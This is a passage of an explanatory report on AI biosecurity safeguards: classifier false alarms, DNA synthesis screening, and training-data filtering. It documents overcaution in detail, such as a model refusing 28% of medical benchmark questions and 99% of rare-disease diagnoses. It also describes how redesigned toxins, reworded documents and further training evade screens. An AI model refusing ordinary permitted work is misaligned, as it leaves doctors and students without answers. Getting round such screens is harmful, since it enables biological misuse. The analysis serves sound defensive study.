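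In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried 315 harmful requests in ten languages on 61 configurations of models from five developers. They found that 22 of the configurations were most vulnerable in English, although researchers have often found chatbots easier to misuse in languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Javanese. The Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English but only 12.3% in Bengali, and failure to understand Bengali explained little of the gap. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

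These tests show that a developer can't infer a safeguard's performance in one language from its performance in another. They measured the models' own refusals, without a separate filter, so they don't show how well an output classifier handles translations. The models were also less consistent in languages with little training text. The same request might get a refusal on one attempt and an unsafe answer on the next, so a tester who tries each translation only once could easily miss the failure.

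## What filtering by meaning costs legitimate biology and medicine

A classifier that recognises the bread recipe in any wording may also flag harmless text with similar content, such as a lesson on why dough rises, a question about a loaf that came out flat or a recipe for focaccia. The classifier needs a cutoff for how much similarity to allow, and it will most often block people whose work falls near that cutoff.

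In biology, legitimate and harmful work can require exactly the same knowledge and techniques. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A toxicology student, a doctor treating a snakebite and a poisoner might all ask how a venom works, and the correct answer is the same for all three. A classifier that reads only the conversation may be unable to tell them apart, especially since, as Anthropic notes, sophisticated attackers present dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

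### Rare harm and many false alarms

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag harmless exchanges if harmful ones are rare. Suppose a chatbot handles a million exchanges, ten of them harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. (For comparison, the last of the Anthropic designs in the previous section refused 0.05% of real traffic.)

| | Harmful | Harmless |
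|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 500 |
| Passed | 0.5 | 999,490 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 |

On average, the classifier produces about 500 false alarms for nine or ten hits, so its precision is under 2%. If π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The false-positive rate f would have to fall to about one in 100,000, roughly a fiftieth of its present value, for half of the flags to be correct at the same recall.

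The overall rate also doesn't show who gets the false alarms. If biology makes up 1% of traffic, or 10,000 exchanges, and all 500 false alarms fall there, the classifier blocks about 5% of biology exchanges, a hundred times the overall rate. Someone who asked 20 biology questions would have a 64% chance of at least one block if the blocks fell at random. In practice they would probably cluster by topic, so a virologist might be blocked every day while an ecologist is never blocked.

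### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserved for vetted organisations, but with stricter safeguards so that the public could use it. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said its earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough, because well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research and the newer models were better at scientific work. For instance, Mythos models had outperformed specialised protein models at predicting a property of viruses that deliver gene therapies.

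Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with a classifier that covered most biology and chemistry requests, intending to narrow it later. When the classifier flagged a request, the system used a less capable, older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as a fallback and told the user. A fallback can limit uplift while still giving the user an answer, provided the older model can handle ordinary questions but not dangerous ones. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 as lacking the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

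Sending flagged questions to an older model instead of refusing them reduces the harm from each false alarm. If the older model's answer is worth 90% as much to the user as the newer model's, 500 false alarms lose about as much value as 50 refusals. A developer with this fallback can therefore tolerate the extra false alarms from a broader classifier.

Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. But that figure covers sessions on every subject, including coding and letter writing, so it is compatible with a classifier that blocks nearly every biology question. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and every one of them triggered a fallback, 97% of sessions would still involve none.

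The launch drew complaints at once. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from AI researchers, who learned that a model promoted with strong claims about drug discovery would reroute questions about biological and chemical research. An American export-control order soon forced Anthropic to withdraw the model, and more complaints followed when it returned on 1 July. NDTV Profit (2026) collected screenshots that users had posted on X, which reportedly showed the safeguards flagging questions about how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, what mitochondria do and what remains unanswered in cancer research. One doctor called the safeguards nonsense and asked whether this was how Anthropic supported science.

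Screenshots show that such blocks happened, but not how often. In the mitochondria case, the user still got a basic answer, with a notice that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now".

### Refusals on medical questions

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, a July 2026 preprint by Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, gives a better idea of the scale. They asked the model 6,845 questions from eight benchmarks and counted refusals separately from wrong answers.

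| Benchmark | Material | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Diagnosing rare diseases from symptoms | 1,122 | 99.4% |
| PathVQA | Microscope images of tissue | 171 | 41.5% |
| PubMedQA | Findings of research papers | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedQA | American medical licensing exams | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist medical exams | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist exams with clinical images | 400 | 8.0% |
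| VQA-RAD and SLAKE | Radiology images | 429 | 0% |

Fable 5 refused 28% of the questions overall. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5 each refused at most 0.4% in any of the text benchmarks.

Refusals made Fable 5 look less capable than it was. With refusals counted as errors, it scored 79.7% on MedQA, the lowest of the four models. On the questions it answered, it scored 96.6%, slightly above the others. Excluding the refused questions could have inflated this score if they were hard, but most were not. Of the 258 questions Fable 5 did not get right, mostly because it refused them, 215 were answered correctly by all three other models.

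Okonkwo and colleagues found that the refusals were concentrated in basic science. In MedQA, Step 1 of the licensing exam, which tests the science students learn before they treat patients, supplied 92.3% of the refused questions but only 45.1% of the answered ones. In the MedXpertQA image set, 62.5% of refusals fell under "Basic Science", against 13.6% of the answered questions, though those refusals numbered only 20. Many of the refused questions described a patient but asked about anatomy, physiology or how a drug acts. A classifier built to detect research biology might plausibly mistake these questions for it, since both are about mechanisms.

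RareBench showed a different pattern. The researchers gave the model a list of a patient's symptoms, told it to act as a decision-support system for a specialist, and asked for ten possible diagnoses. It refused all but seven cases. When they retried the refused cases with the same symptoms but without the clinical role, it answered 104 and refused the other 1,011.

Refusals in this second round depended heavily on the disease. In a collection of mostly inherited metabolic disorders, such as phenylketonuria, Fable 5 again refused 99.7% of cases. In a smaller collection, where the answered cases were mostly autoimmune diseases of adults, such as lupus, it refused 48.8%. (The paper attributes these rates to the first prompt, but they match the total refusals in the second round.) But the disease did not fully determine the outcome. Of three cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of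 connective tissue, the model answered two and refused one.

Changing the framing of the request recovered only 9.3% of the refused cases, as one would expect from a classifier that responds to content. A doctor whose harmless question is refused therefore can't easily get an answer by rewording it.

### What the study can't establish

In a black-box test, Okonkwo and colleagues could send questions and read the results but couldn't look inside the system, so they can't say whether the biology classifier, the model's own training or something else caused the refusals. They asked each question only once, so they also can't say how often a second attempt would succeed.

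They found no sign of the fallback that Anthropic had described. The system labeled all 1,945 refusals as responses from Fable 5, although the researchers caution that this label may not reliably record internal routing. Most refusals were empty, but 39 of the 305 on the MedXpertQA text questions contained substantial clinical reasoning, which suggests that the system sometimes stopped an answer already under way. The researchers used Anthropic's programming interface, not its chat service. Anthropic's launch announcement mentions a mode that blocks responses instead of falling back, which might explain the result, but the study does not confirm that this mode was on.

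A user whose question is filtered gets no answer unless the fallback passes it to the older model, Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scored 95.0% on MedQA, so a student would lose very little by getting its answer instead. On the MedXpertQA image questions, it scored 62.3%, compared with 80.2% for Fable 5 on the questions it answered. The two models' scores cover slightly different sets of questions, but they suggest that a specialist would lose much more than a student.

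Okonkwo and colleagues argue that if the biology classifier caused the refusals, it was operating well outside its stated scope, which they take to be dual-use work such as predicting how genetic changes affect viruses. This seems too generous to the original design. Anthropic used the virus example to show what the model could do, and said in the same announcement that the classifier would cover most biology and chemistry requests, a description that includes diagnosing an inherited disease.

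### Anthropic's reply and the August revision

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and had known this would frustrate legitimate users. It defended the decision by saying that its own tests showed the model could significantly help a malicious actor, and that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It said the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

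This argument supports restricting virology better than it supports restricting questions about caterpillars, since books on metamorphosis are in any school library. Anthropic says it blocked a "safety margin" of content that was very likely benign because the classifier could not yet separate it well enough from dual-use research. It doesn't claim that the caterpillar question was dangerous. Anthropic and its critics therefore largely agree that many of the blocked questions were harmless, but disagree about whether it should have released the model with such an imprecise filter.

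To revise the classifier, Anthropic rewrote its rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained it on new examples. Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its own tests. Users could now expect Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and help with clinical tasks. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to a less capable model, by then Opus 5.

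The 85% reduction may not apply to all false alarms. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September for the next version of the model, describes it as a reduction for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose that 300 of the 500 false alarms in the earlier example came from such requests and 200 from legitimate researchers. If the classifier raised 85% fewer false alarms of both kinds, 75 would remain, or 0.75% of biology exchanges. If the improvement applied only to elementary questions, 245 would remain, or about 2.5%.

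The count of false positives also depends on what Anthropic considers a mistake. When the classifier blocks a virologist working on a vaccine, it is following its rules, which restrict virology, even though the exchange was harmless. A developer can therefore report fewer false positives while the people with the most use for the model see little change.

Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but this is vaguer than a measured miss rate. The 85% figure also comes from Anthropic. Okonkwo and colleagues tested the system before the revision, so their refusal rates no longer apply. Repeating their test would be a good independent check of the improvement.

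The safeguards still caused some problems. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that over-blocking had become a running joke and that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task. Stopping is especially disruptive when the model is working alone on a long task. In Anthropic's September results for OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened.

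### Access for vetted researchers

A developer can check whether someone who asks about venom works in a hospital before giving that person access, which a text filter can't do. Anthropic announced at the June launch that it would let a small number of life scientists use Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed. By September, this plan had become the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. Participants use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, while the restrictions in other fields stay in place. Anthropic had enrolled its first participants by then, but only American organisations could use the model.

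In November 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and said the safeguards were just as robust. The new figure covers all biology blocks, so it can't simply be combined with the earlier 85%. Most biology research tasks still go to Opus 5. Researchers who need more can apply to the verification programme for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the company keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

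Vetting lets a developer keep a strict filter for the public without applying it to every virologist. It also shifts some of the burden to people who can't easily prove who they are or what they work on. A university laboratory can apply as an organisation, but a student between posts or a parent reading about a child's metabolic disorder probably can't. They depend on how well the public classifier separates their questions from dual-use research, and on how well the fallback model answers when the classifier wrongly flags them.

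## Equivalent forms of molecules and genetic sequences

An answer about biology or chemistry may contain chemical names, formulas or a genetic sequence as well as sentences. These also have equivalents that an exact-match filter misses. Some equivalents are different ways of writing the same thing, such as 230 °C and 446 °F for an oven temperature. A program can usually convert these to one standard form and compare them. Others are different things that do a similar job, such as yeast and baking powder, which both make dough rise. These have no shared standard form, so screening for both requires predicting what each one does.

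### One molecule in several notations

Chemists can write caffeine in all these ways:

| Notation | Caffeine |
|---|---|
| Common name | caffeine |
| Systematic name | 1,3,7-trimethylpurine-2,6-dione |
| CAS registry number | 58-08-2 |
| SMILES | CN1C=NC2=C1C(=O)N(C(=O)N2C)C |
| SMILES, starting from another atom | O=C1N(C)C(=O)N(C)C2=C1N(C)C=N2 |
| InChI | InChI=1S/C8H10N4O2/c1-10-4-9-6-5(10)7(13)12(3)8(14)11(6)2/h4H,1-3H3 |

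The systematic name describes the structure, so a chemist can read from it that three methyl groups (each a carbon atom with three hydrogens) sit at positions 1, 3 and 7 of a double ring called purine. The registry number, from the Chemical Abstracts Service, is only a catalogue number. Its last digit guards against typing errors. It is calculated by multiplying the other digits, from right to left, by 1, 2, 3 and 4 and adding the results. Here the sum is 8 + 0 + 24 + 20 = 52, so the last digit is 2. A program can therefore reject a mistyped number, but it needs the catalogue to identify the molecule.

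SMILES describes a molecule by going from atom to atom and writing down each one, so the result depends on where the writer starts. Ethanol, the alcohol in wine, is CCO from one end and OCC from the other. The two SMILES strings for caffeine in the table describe the same molecule, but a filter that stored only one would let the other through.

InChI, the International Chemical Identifier, removes this variation by numbering the atoms according to fixed rules, so the starting point no longer matters. The string begins with the chemical formula, followed by which atoms are joined (after "/c") and where the hydrogens are (after "/h"). A developer could convert every name and notation in an answer to InChI and then search a list with a single entry for caffeine. A hash function can also turn each InChI into a 27-character InChIKey, and a list of these keys, like a Bloom filter, contains no readable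 entries.

The program still has to recognise that the text mentions a molecule. Any reader can tell that "the stimulant in coffee" is caffeine, but no chemical converter will accept the phrase. Mixtures and salts are also hard to match. Caffeine citrate combines caffeine with citric acid and has its own InChI, so the program must separate the two components before it searches the list. In some molecules, a hydrogen atom moves so easily between two positions that chemists treat both versions as one substance. The standard InChI gives both versions the same identifier in many of these pairs, but not all.

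A standard form can also be too coarse to distinguish different molecules. Theophylline, an asthma drug, and theobromine, a mild stimulant in chocolate, both have the formula C₇H₈N₄O₂, so a filter that compared only formulas could not block one without blocking the other.

### One protein, many DNA sequences

DNA is written in four letters, A, C, G and T. To make a protein, a cell reads the DNA in groups of three letters, called codons. Of the 4³ = 64 possible codons, three mark the end of a protein. The other 61 each stand for one of 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, so most amino acids have several codons.

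Take a chain of three amino acids: glycine, leucine and serine. Glycine has four codons, and leucine and serine have six each. The number of DNA sequences that encode the chain is

4 × 6 × 6 = 144.

The DNA sequences GGT CTT TCA and GGA TTG AGC encode the same three amino acids but match at only three of their nine letters. If each amino acid in a 100-amino-acid protein had three codons, the protein would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible DNA sequences, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, which is too many for any list to include.

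If a program translates DNA into amino acids before comparing it with the list, a single entry for glycine-leucine-serine matches all 144 DNA sequences that encode it. This is much easier than reducing every paraphrase of "Knead the dough for 10 minutes" to a standard sentence, because the genetic code is a fixed table with 64 rows. The program may not know where the first codon begins or which of DNA's two strands encodes the protein, but it can translate each strand from three starting points and compare all six results with the list.

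Some DNA, such as the stretches that control when a gene is active, doesn't encode a protein, so programs have to compare it as DNA. Translating DNA into a protein sequence also discards some information. Two DNA sequences for the same protein can differ in how much of it a given cell produces, so they may not be equally useful in a laboratory. That difference doesn't matter for a filter that checks only which protein a sequence encodes.

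### Different molecules with similar effects

Theophylline and theobromine are each caffeine with one methyl group missing, from a different position in each. All three compounds act on the body in related ways, though not equally strongly. Each has its own InChI, so a list with only caffeine's would miss the other two.

A chemist could instead write one rule for the whole family, requiring the same double ring with either a hydrogen or a methyl group at each of the three positions. This rule covers 2³ = 8 molecules. If each position could hold any of ten groups, the rule would cover a thousand, including some that nobody has ever made. A program can check whether a structure fits the rule without a list of the molecules it covers.

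But the rule describes a structure, which is an imperfect guide to the effect. One of the eight molecules is xanthine, which has no methyl groups. The body produces it when breaking down old DNA, and it doesn't keep anyone awake. Modafinil does keep people awake, but its structure is quite different. Someone who used the rule to screen for stimulants would flag xanthine and miss modafinil.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has three lists, or schedules, of chemicals. They name some compounds individually and describe some families by a common core and the groups that may be attached to it. The schedules include toxic chemicals and the precursors used to make them. Governments use the schedules to decide which chemicals they must declare and open to inspection.

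However, the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon doesn't depend on the schedules. It covers any toxic chemical or precursor unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, farming or industry, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Waterworks use chlorine, which isn't in any schedule, to make drinking water safe, but it becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it to poison people. The definition also covers substances that the schedules have missed. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent that wasn't in the schedules. It was already a chemical weapon under the treaty's definition when member states added its family to the schedules the following year.

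An output filter can use the treaty's lists and family patterns, but it can't easily apply the purpose test because, unlike an inspector, it can't visit a factory, count the drums and check whether the quantities make sense for the product.

### How DNA suppliers check orders

Suppliers of synthetic DNA have had to deal with equivalent genetic sequences for about twenty years. Laboratories send them a sequence as text, and they make the molecule. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces screening to 2002, when researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. By the mid-2000s, private groups had written screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily.

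Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* (2026), gives an industry insider's account of how DNA suppliers screen orders. The supplier first checks the order for sequences associated with pathogens, toxins or other risks. If it finds one, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A vaccine laboratory whose order is flagged therefore still gets it if it gives good answers. Anthropic's verification programme for researchers works on a similar principle.

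Most software for the sequence check works by similarity. According to *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026), it compares an order with a comprehensive database and flags the order if the best match is a known "sequence of concern". If the best match is something else, the supplier can clear the order.

A common measure of similarity is identity:

identity = matching positions / positions compared.

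Human and pig insulin both have 51 amino acids and differ at one of them, so their identity is 50/51, or 98%. They do the same job, and people with diabetes injected pig insulin for decades. But identity, like the BLEU score for text, can mislead in both directions. Myoglobin stores oxygen in muscle, and haemoglobin carries it in blood. Myoglobin and one of the haemoglobin chains match at only about a quarter of their positions, yet they fold into similar shapes and both bind oxygen. In sickle-cell disease, one amino acid in a haemoglobin chain of 146 has changed, which leaves the identity at 99.3% but makes people seriously ill.

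*Beyond sequence similarity* identifies two kinds of error that arise because screeners define sequences of concern mainly by the organism they come from. Screeners flag harmless genes that belong to a regulated pathogen, and they can miss a hazardous sequence that doesn't resemble anything known. The second error is more serious because the purpose of screening is to rule out danger.

Some screening systems instead predict which changes to a dangerous sequence would probably leave it working, store pieces of the predicted variants, and check each order for exact matches. This is still exact-match filtering, with a list of paraphrases generated in advance. It is more practical for proteins than for English, because there are only 20 amino acids and biologists know a good deal about which ones can replace each other. But it catches only the variants that the system predicted.

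### The Paraphrase Project

In 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry that someone could use freely available AI tools to redesign a toxin so that screening software wouldn't recognise it. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how this concern led to a two-year study. The name is an analogy with language, where paraphrasing a protein means changing its amino acid sequence while keeping its biological function.

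In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used open-source design software to generate thousands of variants of proteins of concern. They then tested, entirely on computers, whether the suppliers' screening tools would detect them. Some of the tools, which had been built to recognise the natural versions, could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences.

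The researchers worked with four DNA synthesis companies to test the tools and write updates, and the companies began using the updates before the paper came out. An earlier version of the study, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (2024), reports that the updated tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that were more likely, by computer measures, to keep the original function.

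This is good evidence that screening can adapt to paraphrased proteins. But the figure is an average over several tools, which can hide a weak one, and it leaves out the variants that were less likely to work according to the computer measures.

Only laboratory tests could show how many of the variants would have worked, and nobody made the proteins to test them because a working variant of a toxin would have been dangerous. Suppose a tool missed 30 variants that the computer measures rated as likely to function. It would have let through three dangerous sequences if one in ten of those worked, and 27 if nine in ten did. Some of the variants that the measures rated poorly might also have worked.

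*Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* accepts that AI-designed proteins can get past current screening, but adds that researchers have confirmed the function of only some of them in the laboratory.

The study also began with proteins already known to be dangerous. When the paper appeared, one scientist told the Science Media Centre that predicting harmful proteins nobody has created yet would be a significant challenge. A screener can't look for variants of a protein that isn't on any list, so it would have to work out what the protein does from its sequence alone.

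### Whether language models can judge a sequence

A developer might hope that a classifier that can recognise a paraphrased recipe can also recognise a paraphrased toxin. In *BioFirewall*, Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) describe a program of the same name that checks plans for editing human genomes before anyone carries them out. To find out whether a general-purpose language model could do part of the program's job, they asked three Claude models whether each of 844 protein sequences was hazardous. The set contained 482 safe stand-ins for toxins and 362 benign sequences.

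| Model | Toxin stand-ins it declined to judge | Benign sequences it declined to judge | Toxin stand-ins it flagged, of those it judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0 of 482 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% | 2 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% | 32 of 114 |

Haiku judged every sequence and allowed all the toxin stand-ins. It based its explanations on features it counted in each sequence, and often described the stand-ins as defensins, which are proteins that help the body fight infection. Many of the stand-ins do have a similar shape to defensins, so Haiku identified the form reasonably well but drew the wrong conclusion about the function. It flagged only one sequence, a benign one, because it mistook two valid letters for errors.

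Sonnet and Opus mostly declined to answer. They declined toxin stand-ins more often than benign sequences, so a refusal is some evidence of a hazard. If we count every refusal as a warning, both models caught 83% of the stand-ins. But Sonnet would also have blocked 38% of the benign sequences, and Opus 8% (the 7% it refused plus a few it judged and flagged). When the models did give a verdict, they missed most of the stand-ins.

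A specialised classifier that Mahaboob Ali and colleagues built on ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences much as a language model is trained on text, did much better. At the same 8% false-positive rate as Opus, it caught 98.8% of the toxin stand-ins. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, it caught 72%, while a method based on sequence similarity caught 21%. The researchers had kept groups of related sequences together, so none of the test sequences closely resembled the training examples. This makes the test hard for a similarity method, but function also matters most in such cases.

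The 72% is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 43% to 89%, and may partly reflect a shortcut. A simpler classifier that used only how much of each amino acid a sequence contained, not their order, caught 56%. A version of the tested classifier that couldn't use this shortcut still ranked toxin stand-ins above benign sequences very well overall, but caught only 54% at the strict false-positive rate. The released version of BioFirewall uses a smaller ESM-2 model and a simpler comparison instead of the tested classifier.

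All three models in the table come from Anthropic, so they may share weaknesses. In a separate test on 200 of the sequences, the researchers added two models from other developers. Qwen3-next-80b allowed nearly all the stand-ins it judged. DeepSeek-v4-flash flagged 78% of them, along with 18% of the benign sequences, but the researchers captured no response for 65 of the 200. An earlier measurement of DeepSeek had found that it flagged none, and results that change this much between versions are a poor basis for a safeguard.

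The study used ordinary models prompted to act as judges. It didn't test the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI train specifically for biology. Still, it suggests that developers shouldn't assume a classifier for written answers can read a sequence inside one. They could instead use a program to detect sequences and pass them to a specialised screener.

Mahaboob Ali and colleagues also checked whether BioFirewall would get in the way of legitimate work, and it refused none of 288 harmless plans. When a test finds no errors in n independent trials, the true error rate is below

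1 − 0.05^(1/n)

with 95% confidence. For n = 288, this is about 1%. But 280 of the plans were copies of one template with a different gene name filled in, and the rest came from two other templates. If only the three templates count as independent, the limit rises to 63%. The researchers report both figures, and the second is a useful warning about any low refusal rate that comes from many similar test questions.

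### American rules on DNA orders

Governments have begun to require what suppliers had been doing voluntarily. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the United States made it a condition of federal life sciences funding in April 2024 that scientists buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed the framework. A May 2025 executive order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework.

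Before the replacement arrived, the existing standard was due to change on 13 October 2026 to require suppliers to screen sequences by what they do rather than by what they resemble. Eleven days before that deadline, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued the guidance meant to explain how.

The White House published its new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, sets out the main changes. Researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, which have to verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Suppliers must also use screening software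 that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Suppliers largely vouched for themselves under the 2024 framework, but NIST will now test them, including by red teaming. NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. That algorithm will largely determine how far American screening moves from judging sequences by resemblance towards judging them by function.

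The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. But the policy doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the rest of the market, and Gammack reports that California has been considering a law too.

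*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) discusses work on similar rules in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. It suggests that American requirements could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American customers.

Several experts welcomed the American policy but doubted that it would be enough, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("US issues new rules on synthetic DNA"), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but questioned whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch, so screening orders leaves other routes open.

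Gronvall also raised the problem of benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the laboratory itself. Under the new policy, these machines must reject any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. The rule applies only to new machines. Manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back existing ones, but they don't have to.

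## Blocking an answer compared with removing knowledge from the model

An output filter doesn't change the model itself, so a model that could write out the bread recipe can still do so whenever the filter is missing, faulty or switched off. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filter, just as a laboratory with its own DNA synthesiser can make DNA without a supplier's checks.

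A company that runs its model as an online service can repair a faulty filter and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't do either, and can't recall the copies. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) estimate that the capabilities of open models are only six to twelve months behind those of closed ones. Developers of open models therefore have a strong reason to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model itself. They can use data filtering, which removes hazardous documents before training, or unlearning, which tries to remove the knowledge afterwards.

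### Filtering documents before training

To test data filtering, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had picked out of scientific papers related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stay in the training data.
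2. A classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it considers hazardous.

The "strong" version of the filter skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more listed terms. The "weak" version does the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but uses both the word list and the classifier for the last 50 billion, which contain more scientific text. In that last portion, about half of the documents flagged by the word list passed the classifier and were kept.

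O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of multiple-choice questions. Its biology questions cover knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself, which serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Random guessing gets 25% right, but always choosing the longest option gets 46%. To reduce the effect of such shortcuts, they dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. They also ran a second test in which they never showed the model the four options together, and checked which one it gave the highest probability.

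| | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, options hidden | Average on four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filters removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing in the first test and nearly all of it in the second. General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves a model. The unfiltered model also had fairly little knowledge to remove, and a larger model might reconstruct more from the remaining documents.

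### Attempts to put the knowledge back

Anyone who has a model's parameters can train it further. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related papers, and report that the models substantially resisted this training throughout. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, typically failed within several hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous text. It soon stopped working even when the further training used only Wikipedia articles. The same training did not affect the filtered models' scores.

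In the 2026 version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many. The training took about 17 hours on two processors, and someone who could manage 100 steps could almost certainly manage thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how much effort it would take to assemble an effective dataset of truly hazardous material.

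Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this in the biology test, but no combination of defences worked once the researchers also trained the model further.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model that has to look something up gives the user limited uplift, because the user could look it up too. This is less reassuring in the first of Bogen and colleagues' chemistry cases, where the user already has the text but needs it explained.

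### A reworded document still teaches the model

The first stage of the pipeline has the same weakness as exact matching. Suppose a developer wants to keep bread recipes out of the training data and lists the terms "knead", "prove", "instant yeast" and "strong white flour". The original recipe contains all four, so it goes to the classifier. The paraphrase from the first section uses "work it by hand", "wait", "fast-acting yeast" and "bread flour" instead, so it stays in the training data. The model can then learn all ten numbers from it, just as Yang and colleagues' models learned exam answers from rephrased questions.

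The classifier can't correct this mistake, because it checks only the documents that the word list has flagged. It can prevent a pizza recipe from being removed, but the reworded bread recipe never reaches it. The strong version doesn't use a classifier.

The word list did better in practice than the bread example suggests. It flagged 98% of the hazardous-topic documents in a test set, most of which a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles. A virology lecture rewritten from a paper probably keeps most of the paper's technical terms. But the test documents came almost entirely from scientific papers, so the result is weak evidence that the list would catch an explanation in everyday language.

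A developer could close the gap by running the classifier on every document. Building and running the full two-stage pipeline took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. Classifying about 9% of the documents took 0.25% as much as training, so classifying all of them would take roughly 3% if they were similar in length. That seems reasonable for a developer worried about paraphrases.

### Filtering single tokens

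If a travel article contains one sentence about how long bakers in a certain village knead their dough, a document filter has to remove the whole article or keep that sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from short quotations in English documents, so a model can learn from a few stray sentences.

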